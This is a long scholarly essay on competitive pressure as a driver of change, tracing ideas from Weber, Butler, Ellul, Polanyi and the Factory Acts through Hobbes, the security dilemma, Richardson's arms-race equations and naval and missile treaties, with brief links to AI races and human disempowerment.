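In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the Yale sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell thought that competition had become a minor cause of organisational change since Weber's time. They took from Weber three causes of bureaucratization: competition between firms, competition between states, and middle-class demands for equal treatment under the law. Firms and states had since become bureaucratic, yet organisations were still growing more alike. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the pressure now came mainly from the state and the professions. They called the process "institutional isomorphism" and divided it into three mechanisms.

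Coercive isomorphism results from pressure by organisations that have power over others. A government may require every factory to install pollution controls, or tax law may oblige a small charity to hire an accountant. The pressure can also be informal, as when a large donor expects the charities it supports to have the same kind of board and annual report.

In mimetic isomorphism, managers who cannot tell which methods work copy an organisation that looks successful. In the late nineteenth century the Japanese government sent officials abroad to study foreign models and based its new navy and postal system on Britain's. A century later American companies were copying Japanese management. Copying may not make an organisation much more efficient, but it can show that the organisation is trying to improve.

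Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. Managers who attended similar universities, read the same journals and belong to the same associations learn similar ideas of good practice, and they take these ideas from one employer to the next. They also tend to hire people like themselves. Two hospitals in different cities may therefore have almost identical departments even though they have never competed for patients.

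DiMaggio and Powell built on John Meyer and Brian Rowan's idea that organisations conform to "rationalized myths" about what a proper organisation looks like, as Boxenbaum summarises it in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*. The best early test was Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), which studied how American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Cities adopted the rules quickly where the state required them. Where it didn't, a city's characteristics predicted whether it adopted them early, which suggests that the first adopters had practical problems to solve. Those characteristics did not predict later adoption, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that by then cities were adopting the rules because a proper city was expected to have them.

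Cities suit this theory because they rarely go out of business. DiMaggio and Powell accepted that competition still explains a good deal where markets are free and open, and that it may explain why the first organisations adopt an innovation. Syverson's concrete plants, with many rivals within a short drive, probably fit Marx's account better than theirs. But DiMaggio and Powell's argument makes it harder to infer compulsion from the fact that every firm in an industry has adopted a practice, because the firms may have copied each other without checking whether abstaining would have hurt them. In that case they might drop the practice after a well-designed trial, whereas firms under real competitive pressure would need an enforceable agreement.

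### Butler's machines

About fifty years before Weber compared officials to a machine, Samuel Butler wondered whether machines might be a new form of life. Butler, a young sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote to the Christchurch *Press* in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. His letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", traced the descent of machines from the lever to the steam engine and compared the shrinking of clocks into watches to the evolution of smaller animals. He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, though they might be quite well looked after. He still called for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and said that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

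In his letter, Butler describes machines evolving but gives no clear reason why people go on improving them. He gives one in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Machines cannot struggle with each other as animals do, so they depend on people to do it for them. Anyone who fails to promote the better machines and scrap the worse ones will be "left behind in the race of competition". This competitive-compulsion argument is more complete than the one in the letter. After a civil war over the question, the Erewhonians escape the compulsion by destroying every machine invented in the previous 271 years. This is easier for them because they live behind a mountain range and have no industrial neighbours.

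It's hard to know how seriously to take any of this. In 1865 Butler published another piece in the *Press*, "Lucubratio Ebria", which treated machines as extra limbs that extend human powers. If that is right, the winner of a competition between machines is the person with the better machine, not the machine itself. Still, Butler had a documented influence on computing. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, referred to *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture when he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Dan Hendrycks's 2023 evolutionary argument about AI agents has a similar structure.

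### Ellul and the most efficient method

Jacques Ellul, a French historian of law and lay theologian, thought that people would yield to technology even without pressure from competitors. His *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964) is about "technique", his term for all the methods that people have arrived at rationally and that are the most efficient available at a given time. Technique includes machines, but also accounting, propaganda, surgery and military drill.

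Ellul described technical choice as automatic. He argued that once people have found one method to be the most efficient, they no longer really choose, because nobody can defend a method that everyone knows to be worse. The chosen method then creates problems that only further techniques can solve. Factories, for instance, draw workers into cities, and cities need traffic control, sewers and police. Because techniques depend on one another, Ellul thought people could not keep the good ones and discard the rest.

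Ellul says in the book that a country or a person who faces a technically stronger opponent can resist only by adopting comparable techniques, and so submits to technique whether they win or lose. But he didn't think rivalry was the source of the process. "Capitalism did not create our world; the machine did," he wrote, and he argued that capitalists sometimes hold technique back by suppressing inventions that threaten their existing investments. Ellul had studied Marx closely and taught courses on him for decades, so he departed deliberately from Marx's account.

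Ellul's argument is weakest in its use of the word "efficient". A method is efficient only relative to a goal and a list of drawbacks to count against it. Suppose a lender can decide applications by software in a minute or by human review in a day. The software is more efficient if the goal is to process as many applications as possible. If the lender also cares about wrongful refusals, the answer depends on how many the reviewers catch and how much each one matters. Ellul's claim that technique makes the choice for people holds only if they already agree on the goal, and often they don't, as social constructionist critics later insisted. He might reply that people tend to adopt whichever goals are easiest to measure. This is plausible, but it describes a human habit that some institutions resist better than others.

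### Heilbroner and Winner

The American economist Robert Heilbroner gave competition a much larger role in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He began with Marx's remark, from the 1847 book against Proudhon, that the hand-mill gives a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. Heilbroner divided this into two claims. The first is that technology develops in a more or less fixed order. He cited as evidence that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that no inventions leap far ahead of their age. An inventor needs both the knowledge and the tools. James Watt, for example, could not build a good full-sized steam engine until John Wilkinson found a way to bore an accurate cylinder.

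Heilbroner accepted in part the second claim, that the machines of a period shape its society. A steam-powered mill needs a different workforce from a hand-mill, with more supervision and stricter hours, but a socialist state could run it just as a capitalist could. Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it, describes one historical period better than others. He called this the age of "high capitalism and low socialism", in which markets encourage rapid technical change and the public bodies that might guide it are still weak.

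For Heilbroner, technology seems to drive history mainly because competing firms keep adopting it and nobody controls the result, so stronger public control could reduce its influence. Ellul would have said that the controlling agency would itself be a technique, and Weber that it would be another bureaucracy.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He found the idea of machines with a will of their own unhelpful, but thought people who spoke that way had noticed something real. His explanation has two main parts.

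Winner calls the first the technological imperative. A technology works only if its surroundings meet certain conditions, so anyone who wants to use it has to supply them. A car is of little use without roads, fuel, mechanics and traffic laws. People may freely decide to buy cars and then discover that they have also committed themselves to oil refineries and a highway budget. This can happen without pressure from competitors, as long as people want the technology to work and can't easily go back.

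The second, reverse adaptation, happens when people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. If a lender uses software that predicts only whether a borrower will repay, its managers may come to define a good loan as one that scores well, and forget that they once wanted to help new businesses in the town. Winner saw the same pattern in large technical organisations. They try to control their markets, influence their regulators, look for new missions that suit their existing equipment and promote demand for what they already produce. They may also find or invent a crisis to justify further expansion.

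These organisations are trying to escape competition, so competition cannot be what drives them. Winner's last point also bears on how to interpret appeals to a rival. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. Some people sincerely feared the gap while others found the fear convenient, and it was difficult for outsiders to tell which was which.

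Reverse adaptation is harder to test than Marx's claim about the laggard, because people change their goals for many reasons, including good ones. An organisation that finds a new use for old equipment may just be avoiding waste. Winner's account is most convincing where records show what people wanted before the technology arrived.

### Joy's essay and the text it quoted

Bill Joy brought the argument about dependence to a wide audience of computer scientists with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which *Wired* published in April 2000. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had written much of an influential version of the Unix operating system, so readers could not easily dismiss him as someone who disliked or misunderstood computers.

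Near the beginning, Joy quotes a long passage about intelligent machines. Its author imagines that as society becomes more complex and machines become more capable, people let the machines make more of their decisions "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results than man-made ones". Eventually the decisions become too complex for people to make. Without anyone deliberately handing over power or any machine seizing it, people come to depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. The author also considers a future in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else.

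The author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a former mathematics professor who killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995. The passage comes from *Industrial Society and Its Future*, the manifesto he forced newspapers to publish in 1995 by threatening further attacks. Joy found it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who names Kaczynski only on the following page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. Joy called the attacks murderous and criminally insane, but thought the argument in the passage still needed an answer.

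In *The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism*, Sean Fleming (2022) used Kaczynski's papers to show how heavily he drew on Ellul. Ellul's influence can therefore be traced through Kaczynski and Kurzweil to Joy. The passage also shares Ellul's mechanism, in that people delegate decisions to machines because the machines decide better, and would do so even if they had no rivals.

Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robotic industries to compete with each other for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. Joy complained of the "competitive pressures" of global capitalism, which he thought were driving research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology forward without any plan. His essay thus traces the same fear both to competition and to people's willingness to hand over decisions to machines for the sake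 of better results. An agreement between rivals might relieve the competitive pressure that worried Moravec, but it would do little to stop people from handing over decisions.

Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", a decision not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge and technology. His precedent was the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. The United States did not wait for its main rival to do the same, and it was not conquered as a result. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its own programme, as believers in competitive compulsion would have predicted.

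John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid replied to Joy the same year in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They argued that he had projected changes in technology while assuming that society would stay the same. Their example was genetically modified food, which had recently seemed unstoppable but which companies were struggling to sell after protests by consumers and campaigners.

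## Polanyi: society's protection against the market, 1944 onward

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argued that public resistance of this kind had accompanied markets from the start. Polanyi was a Hungarian economic historian who had left Vienna for England in 1933 as Austrian politics turned authoritarian. He thought the spread of markets since about 1800 had repeatedly provoked laws, trade unions and other institutions that limited what markets could do to people. He called this pattern the double movement. Marx had described owners as bound to obey the laws of competition, but in Polanyi's account other people can change the rules under which those owners compete.

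### Things that nobody makes to sell

Polanyi defined a commodity as something that people produce for sale, such as a shirt. He called labour, land and money "fictitious commodities" because people buy and sell them but don't produce them for sale. Labour is part of a person's life, land is part of nature, and money is a token of purchasing power that banks or governments create.

For most of history, custom and law kept labour and land largely off the market. Guilds regulated wages and apprenticeships, and feudal rules settled who could hold land. Even merchants who put out work to cottagers could manage without a full labour market, because a pause in trade cost them little. A factory owner with expensive, specialised machinery lost money whenever it stood idle, so he needed reliable supplies. Polanyi thought a commercial society could guarantee them only by putting labour, land and money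 up for sale.

The fiction that labor, land and money are ordinary commodities becomes dangerous when prices fall. A shirtmaker can store his shirts or make fewer, but an unemployed worker still has to eat. An owner who treats land purely as a source of income may ruin a river that a whole town uses. Under the gold standard, which tied currencies to gold, a shortage of money could push down prices and bankrupt sound firms, harming the capitalists themselves. Polanyi concluded that no society could leave all three entirely to the market and survive.

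He also argued that the state had created such a market deliberately. "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not," he wrote. In 1795 magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire had decided to top up low wages from local taxes, on a scale linked to the price of bread. Parliament ended such allowances in 1834, which left the poor more dependent on whatever wages they could get. It tied the issue of banknotes more closely to gold in 1844, and opened the country to foreign grain in 1846. Polanyi saw these measures as a single scheme. If prices fell under the gold standard, manufacturers needed wages to fall too, and workers could survive on lower wages only if bread was cheap. The government needed many new officials to carry out the scheme.

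Polanyi's history of Speenhamland has not held up well. He believed the allowances had demoralised rural workers and ruined their productivity. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (2003), by Fred Block and Margaret Somers, showed that he had relied on a royal commission determined to condemn the allowances, and that later research did not support its findings. Wage labour was also common in England long before 1834. But Polanyi needs only the weaker claim that governments set many of the terms on which firms compete, and his evidence for that is strong.

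### Protection without a common plan

Free-market writers of Polanyi's day agreed that there had been a reaction against the market, but blamed it on socialists, nationalists and selfish interest groups. Polanyi replied with a list of laws that the philosopher Herbert Spencer had compiled in 1884 to shame his fellow liberals, including laws that required vaccination, provided for the inspection of gas works and banned coal mines with only one shaft. Most of the politicians who passed these laws believed in free markets and were dealing with one practical problem at a time.

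Polanyi also compared countries. Factory inspection began in England in 1833, in Prussia in 1853, in France in 1874 and in Austria in 1883, under governments that had little else in common. He inferred that the market had created the same needs everywhere. But he says elsewhere in the book that continental countries imitated English methods of protection. This weakens the comparison, because some of the similarity may be due to the kind of copying DiMaggio and Powell described.

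### The Factory Acts

The British Factory Acts are a good test of the theory, because they restricted the practice that Marx thought competition forced on owners. The main limits applied only to textile factories. The Peel Web, a history teaching site, lists them in a chronology.

| Act | Children | Young people aged 13 to 18 | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833 | None under 9, except in silk mills; 9 hours a day and 48 a week for those under 13 | 12 hours a day, 69 a week, no night work | No limit |
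| 1844 | None under 8; 6½ hours a day for those under 13 | 12 hours a day | 12 hours a day |
| 1847 | As in 1844 | 10 hours a day | 10 hours a day |

None of these Acts limited the hours of adult men. But few mills could run without women and young people, so a limit on their hours tended to shorten the day for everyone.

Polanyi credited the ten-hour law to "enlightened reactionaries". Its best-known champions, including Richard Oastler, Michael Sadler and Lord Ashley (later Lord Shaftesbury), were Tories who combined humanitarian feeling with loyalty to the Church and the land. Many of their followers also feared that powerful mill-owners would demand cheap foreign grain, which would reduce English landowners' rents. Most manufacturers and free-trade liberals such as John Bright opposed the law, but John Fielden, the MP who finally carried it, was a major cotton manufacturer. The bill failed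 by ten votes in 1846 and passed easily the next year, according to a factory inspector's history quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1847 Factory Act*.

Polanyi thought that working people were "hardly a factor" in this campaign. That is hard to accept, because textile workers had formed committees across the north of England to demand shorter hours. The economist Nassau Senior, who opposed them, complained in *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837) that workers were trying to make the existing law unworkable in the hope of getting a ten-hour law.

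The 1833 Act created four paid inspectors, whereas earlier Acts had left enforcement to local magistrates. The inspectors checked the mills' records of working hours, children's age certificates and proof of school attendance. In an 1836 report reproduced by the National Archives, boys at the firm of Taylor, Ibbotson & Co. said they had worked from 6 a.m. on a Friday until 4 p.m. on Saturday, stopping only for meals and one hour at midnight. The inspector questioned each boy separately, got the same answers and then went to look at the time book.

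The number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the years after the 1833 Act, according to figures from the economic historian Clark Nardinelli cited in Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts*. Some of the fall probably wasn't real, since parents who needed the money had good reason to lie about a child's age. Nardinelli thought new machinery and rising incomes would have reduced child labour anyway.

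Evasion of the ten-hour limit became a serious problem after 1847. An owner could keep his mill open for fifteen hours and send women and young people in and out in relays, so that each of them supposedly worked only ten. An inspector who found a girl at her machine at 7 p.m. could not tell how long she had been there, and in 1850 a court ruled that relays were legal. Parliament responded the same year by making women and young people work within one fixed period of twelve hours, usually from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals. This lengthened their day to 10½ hours, but an inspector could now show that an owner had broken the law by finding any of them at work outside that period.

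Such a law is a counterexample to the fourth premise of the competitive-compulsion argument, that nobody can enforce restraint. An owner who shortens his hours alone may lose customers to a competing mill, but he has much less to fear if that mill must close at the same time. The Staffordshire potters had wanted a law for this reason. Parliament restrained the mill-owners even though most of them had not wanted one. Outsiders can therefore end a race even if the competitors would rather continue. But the burden may not fall equally. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the 1833 Act favoured large steam-powered mills over water-powered ones, which had to work long hours when the river was high to make up for dry spells.

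### Senior's last hour

Senior, who had held the chair of political economy at Oxford, predicted that a ten-hour day would ruin the cotton industry. He imagined a mill with £80,000 in buildings and machinery and £20,000 for wages and raw materials. It averaged 11½ hours a day and sold £115,000 of goods a year, so each of the day's 23 half-hours accounted for £5,000 of annual sales. By his reckoning, the first 20 half-hours replaced the owner's £100,000, the next covered wear and tear, and the last two produced the £10,000 net profit. He concluded that the profit would disappear if Parliament removed the final hour.

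DeLong (1986), in *Senior's 'last hour'*, calls this an analytical blunder. A mill that runs for less time spins less cotton, so it buys less. Senior's owner spends his £20,000 about five times a year, or about £100,000 in total, on materials and wages, and much of that spending falls when the mill closes earlier. The table shows the result for a day one hour shorter, assuming materials make up 60% of the £100,000.

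| | Sales | Materials and wages | Wear and tear | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11½ hours | £115,000 | £100,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| 10½ hours, by Senior's reasoning | £105,000 | £100,000 | £5,000 | £0 |
| 10½ hours, less cotton, same wages | £105,000 | £94,800 | £5,000 | £5,200 |
| 10½ hours, less cotton, lower wages | £105,000 | £91,300 | £5,000 | £8,700 |

Senior made the same mistake in the other direction. He thought a 13-hour day would more than double the owner's profit, but if materials and wages rose in proportion to the hours, profit would increase only from £10,000 to about £12,000.

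The corrected figures still show a loss, and a large one if wages stay the same. But they rest on the assumption that workers produce no more per hour in a shorter day, and Robert Gardner's experiment at Preston had already cast doubt on that. British exports of cotton cloth also roughly doubled between 1850 and 1860, although Senior had expected foreign mills, which he said worked 13 to 16 hours, to take Britain's export markets for good. The industry used 280 million pounds of raw cotton a year when Senior was writing and more than a billion by 1860. Better machines and growing world demand explain much of this growth, and output is not the same as profit, but the industry would hardly have expanded so fast if it had lost its whole profit.

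### Who acts, and when

Polanyi often wrote that "society" protected itself, which doesn't explain who acted or why they succeeded. His fuller answer was that particular classes respond when society as a whole is in danger, and that a class succeeds when it serves interests wider than its own. This is difficult to test, because anyone can find some wider interest that a campaign served once it has won.

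One of Polanyi's own examples suggests that a society's need for protection is not enough to secure it. He blamed the Indian famines of the later nineteenth century on a free market in grain, which had replaced the local stores that villages kept against a bad harvest. When crops failed, prices rose beyond what people could pay, and they "perished by the million". Indians were in as much danger as anyone in Lancashire, but they had no vote in the Parliament that governed them and few allies there.

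In *Forces of Labor* (2003), the American sociologist Beverly Silver revised Polanyi's account. She argued that people resist when markets upset their established ways of life, but that their success depends on their bargaining power. That power may come from scarce skills, a position in production where a stoppage is expensive, or organisations such as unions. Silver's version explains the difference between Lancashire and India better than Polanyi's does, and it drops his suggestion that protection will come because society needs it.

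### Protection under dictatorship

Polanyi recognized that protection could take inhumane forms. He argued that by the 1920s workers' parties had become strong in parliament while employers still controlled industry, so each side could obstruct the other. When the economy collapsed after 1929, frightened people turned to leaders who promised a way out. In his account, fascism rescued the market economy by destroying democracy in both politics and the workplace. He went too far in denying that the First World War or national traditions did much to cause fascism, since the slump also hit Britain and the United States and neither became fascist. He thought they avoided fascism partly because they left the gold standard early.

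Protection can also reinforce older forms of domination in a democracy. The philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in *A Triple Movement?* (2013) that Polanyi had overlooked struggles for emancipation, which may oppose both the market and its regulators. The Act of 1844 fits her point, since it protected women from very long working days by putting them in the same legal category as teenagers. Fraser would judge a countermovement by whom it frees as well as by how it restrains the market.

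### When capital can leave

A national law cannot bind competitors abroad, and owners may move their money to a country with weaker rules. Polanyi described how, under the gold standard, investors who disliked a government's spending or wage policy could endanger its currency by moving their funds elsewhere. Labour parties left office "to save the currency" in Austria in 1923, Belgium and France in 1926, and Britain and Germany in 1931. Léon Blum's government in France could take office in 1936 only on condition that it let gold leave the country.

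The political scientist John Ruggie drew on Polanyi in one reply to the argument that competition compels. In a 1982 article, he described the economic order after the Second World War as "embedded liberalism", in which governments opened their countries to trade but kept the right to protect their citizens at home. The Bretton Woods agreement of 1944 allowed them to control capital movements. States can therefore extend the rules of competition across borders, but only by agreement, and many later abandoned their capital controls.

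Silver replied that labour conflict follows capital. As carmakers moved production to escape strong unions, new labour movements grew up around their factories in Brazil, South Africa and South Korea. Laws can spread in a similar way. By the early twentieth century, according to the preface to *A History Of Factory Legislation*, factory laws covered more of the world than public libraries or savings banks did. But Austria introduced inspection fifty years after England, and laws that spread this slowly are of little use against a competitor who needs only a few years to win.

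### What a countermovement depends on

Votes help, but they were not decisive in 1847. Polanyi notes that less than 15% of adult men could vote then, so most mill workers relied on sympathetic politicians and on the quarrel between landowners and manufacturers. Votes mattered more on the Continent, where Polanyi thought workers got social insurance sooner than in England partly because they had won the vote earlier.

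A strike works only if the employer needs the people who walk out. Edmund Ashworth, a mill-owner, told Senior that a labourer who lays down his spade leaves eighteen pence of capital idle, whereas a worker who leaves the mill idles £100. Expensive machinery gave mill workers more power to hurt their employer, but machinery could also replace them. Senior reported that manufacturers were installing a self-acting spinning machine, nicknamed "the Cast Iron Spinner", which did without their best-paid workers.

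States also needed healthy soldiers. In 1828 a Prussian general reported that the factory districts of the Rhineland could not supply their quota of recruits, and in 1839 Prussia restricted child labour. Historians disagree about how much the report influenced this law. More broadly, Silver found that twentieth-century governments fighting mass wars made concessions to the workers who filled their armies and arms factories. If AI could do both the work and the fighting, as the argument about gradual disempowerment supposes, people would lose the power they get from being needed as workers and soldiers, and might have only their votes left.

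Scholars have used Polanyi to analyse digital technology by adding to his list of fictitious commodities. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argued that technology companies had turned human experience into a fourth, by recording what people do and selling predictions of what they will do next. Julie Cohen's *Between Truth and Power* (2019) used Polanyi to show how law had helped companies turn data into an economic resource, much as earlier laws had helped create markets in land and labour. Both arguments extend easily to AI, which companies train on text and pictures that people mostly made for other purposes. Hollywood screenwriters, whom studios still needed to write scripts, offered an early example of a countermovement in 2023, when they struck for 148 days and won a contract that prevents studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use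 it.

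## Fear between states: from Hobbes to arms race theory and the AI race

Parliament could shorten the working day because it could punish any British mill-owner who broke the law. States have no such authority above them. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described how people would behave without a power to keep them all in awe, and he thought kings already lived in something like that condition.

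Hobbes begins by arguing that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. Nobody can therefore rely on strength alone. A man who plants and builds on good land can expect others to join forces and take it from him, and they will then face the same danger from someone else. Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence". He thinks the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", or overpowering as many other people as possible before they become a threat.

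Hobbes adds that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they could not survive for long by only defending themselves while the conquerors grew stronger. A few greedy people can therefore force moderate ones to expand. The passage contains both anticipation, because moderates may expand out of fear, and selection, because those who don't expand may disappear.

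Hobbes thought kings suffered less from this than individuals would. They stand "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, but their subjects can work in relative safety behind them. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states also suffer less because they are much harder to destroy than people. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rivals do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could safely ignore minor disturbances in Europe because it was an island, while Austria, with strong powers all around it, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics.

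### The security dilemma

The German-American political scientist John Herz gave the problem its modern name, the security dilemma, in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side without a higher authority fear attack, so each acquires more power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they too prepare for the worst. Herz thought such dilemmas had existed in most periods of history, and that the nuclear standoff was only the most extreme example. In his account, fear alone can keep the process going, even without the lovers of conquest Hobbes described.

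The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament in *History and Human Relations* (1951) and called it "Hobbesian fear". He stressed how hard it is for leaders to see themselves as others do. They know that they mean no harm, but their rivals cannot read their minds. When the rivals take precautions, the leaders see no innocent reason for the precautions and conclude that the rivals must be hostile.

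Better diplomacy could clear up some of these misunderstandings. But Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a state that fully trusts its neighbour's government may worry about the next one.

He also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that shows how officials reasoned about such a choice. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, neither would gain an advantage and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither country would, which would have left both as safe as before and saved the expense.

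### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began trying to describe the causes of war mathematically while he was serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out his equations for two hostile countries with arms x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms increase. The term ky is its reaction to the other country's arms, so a larger k means a stronger reaction. The term −ax is what Richardson called fatigue. The more arms a country already has, the more their cost discourages it from adding to them. The constant g stands for grievances, which lead the country to arm even against a rival with no weapons. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for the other country.

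Suppose the countries are identical, with a, b, g and h all equal to 1, and k equal to l. Their arms stop growing when kx − x + 1 = 0, or x = 1/(1 − k). If k is 0.5, each settles at 2 units of arms. If k is 0.9, each settles at 10. If k is 1.1, the formula gives −10, which is impossible, and their arms grow without limit. The table shows what happens over time, in years, if both start with no arms.

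| Reaction (k) | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 6.5 | 63.9 | 1,474 | No limit |

Doubling the grievances would double the final level in the first two rows, but it could not turn a stable race into a runaway one. That depends on whether kl, the product of the two reactions, exceeds ab. One calm country can therefore stop a race that two nervous ones would continue forever. If k is 1.1 but l is only 0.5, the first country settles at about 4.7 and the second at about 3.3. The calmer country then has fewer arms than its rival, and whether it can tolerate that gap is outside the scope of the equations.

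Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. That spending grew roughly exponentially, as it does in the model when each side reacts strongly to the other. But Smith explains that spending could follow the same path if each country's arms industry and generals were pushing it up for their own reasons, or if both sides were reacting to a third party. Most surveys have found little evidence that stable equations of this kind describe military spending. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both openly became nuclear powers.

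Arms races are also a poor general explanation of war. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. His equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he did not regard them as laws that governments had to obey.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argues that how strongly states react to each other depends on two things. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. If a country can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of defence, each response will be smaller than the increase that provoked it, and the race will level off, as it does when k is below 1 in the symmetric example. The balance also matters in a crisis, because a state that expects the first blow to be decisive has a reason to strike first.

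The second condition is whether other states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. A fortress cannot advance into a neighbour's territory, whereas mobile heavy guns are especially useful for breaking through fortifications. If the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other and will get some warning when a state prepares to attack. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

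| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look the same | 1. Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | 2. A security dilemma, but a milder one: peaceful states can often be safe together |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | 3. Perhaps no security dilemma, but aggression is possible and defence is expensive | 4. Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces |

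The fourth world removes the compulsion, because a state can protect itself without frightening anyone and loses little by waiting if a neighbour starts to arm. The third is less reliable, because a peaceful state may find defence so expensive that it buys offensive weapons. Jervis thinks most of history has looked like the second.

Leaders can also be wrong about which world they live in. Before 1914 European governments believed that a quick attack would win the next war, so they raced to mobilise their armies. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that Europe could have been in the fourth world if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had.

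### Battleships and missile defences

The naval race between Britain and Germany is the standard example of the security dilemma. Smith notes that Britain's policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two combined was a reaction of the kind Richardson described. When Germany began to build a large navy, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did intend to use its navy against Britain, but the British navy could already seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly building faster than it admitted, and they approved eight large warships instead of the four first planned. Germany finished fewer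 ships than the ministers had expected.

But the naval race did not keep escalating. By 1912 Germany was giving priority to its army, and Britain kept its lead. Submarines, mines and coastal defences protected ships in harbour, so each fleet began the war on the defensive, and the pressure to strike first came from the armies. Fear was not the only motive for the race, because Admiral Tirpitz, the architect of the German fleet, had also hoped that it would force Britain to make concessions.

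The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is better evidence that rivals can change the conditions under which they compete. Any American fleet able to defend the Philippines would also have threatened Japan. Japan agreed to keep a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii. These terms made attack harder for both countries. Japan could have captured the Philippines but gone little further, and an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases.

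No international police force enforced the treaty, but battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. The limits on battleships held for more than a decade, though countries competed by building cruisers instead. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which freed it from the limits after 1936. Jervis says the dilemma became insoluble in 1941, when Japan tried to take Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. The treaty had protected two countries that were broadly content with what they held, but by then Japan was no longer content.

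The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Under mutual assured destruction, each superpower was safe because it could destroy the other's cities even after absorbing a first strike. A state that could protect its own cities could threaten its rival with much less fear of retaliation, so city defences counted as offensive. The treaty and a later protocol limited each side to one site with 100 interceptors, and each side could use satellites to look for others. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

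The superpowers may have found this restraint easy because they gave up little. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and the United States closed its only permitted site in 1976, after less than a year of full operation. Both sides kept adding warheads, which they valued more. The two treaties still refute the claim that states without a common ruler can never hold back together. They are weaker evidence that states would hold back from a weapon that might be decisive, or from one that a country could develop in an ordinary laboratory, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly broke the biological weapons ban.

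### Greed or fear

The American political scientist Randall Schweller thinks the security dilemma puts too much of the blame on fear. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), he argued that states would have little to fear if they all wanted only to be secure, and that they arm because some of their neighbours want to expand. By Jervis's own account, Britain and France kept forces after the First World War that hardly threatened Germany, yet Hitler's government looked for ways to break through their defences. Arming is the right response to such a state, and trying to reassure it may be disastrous.

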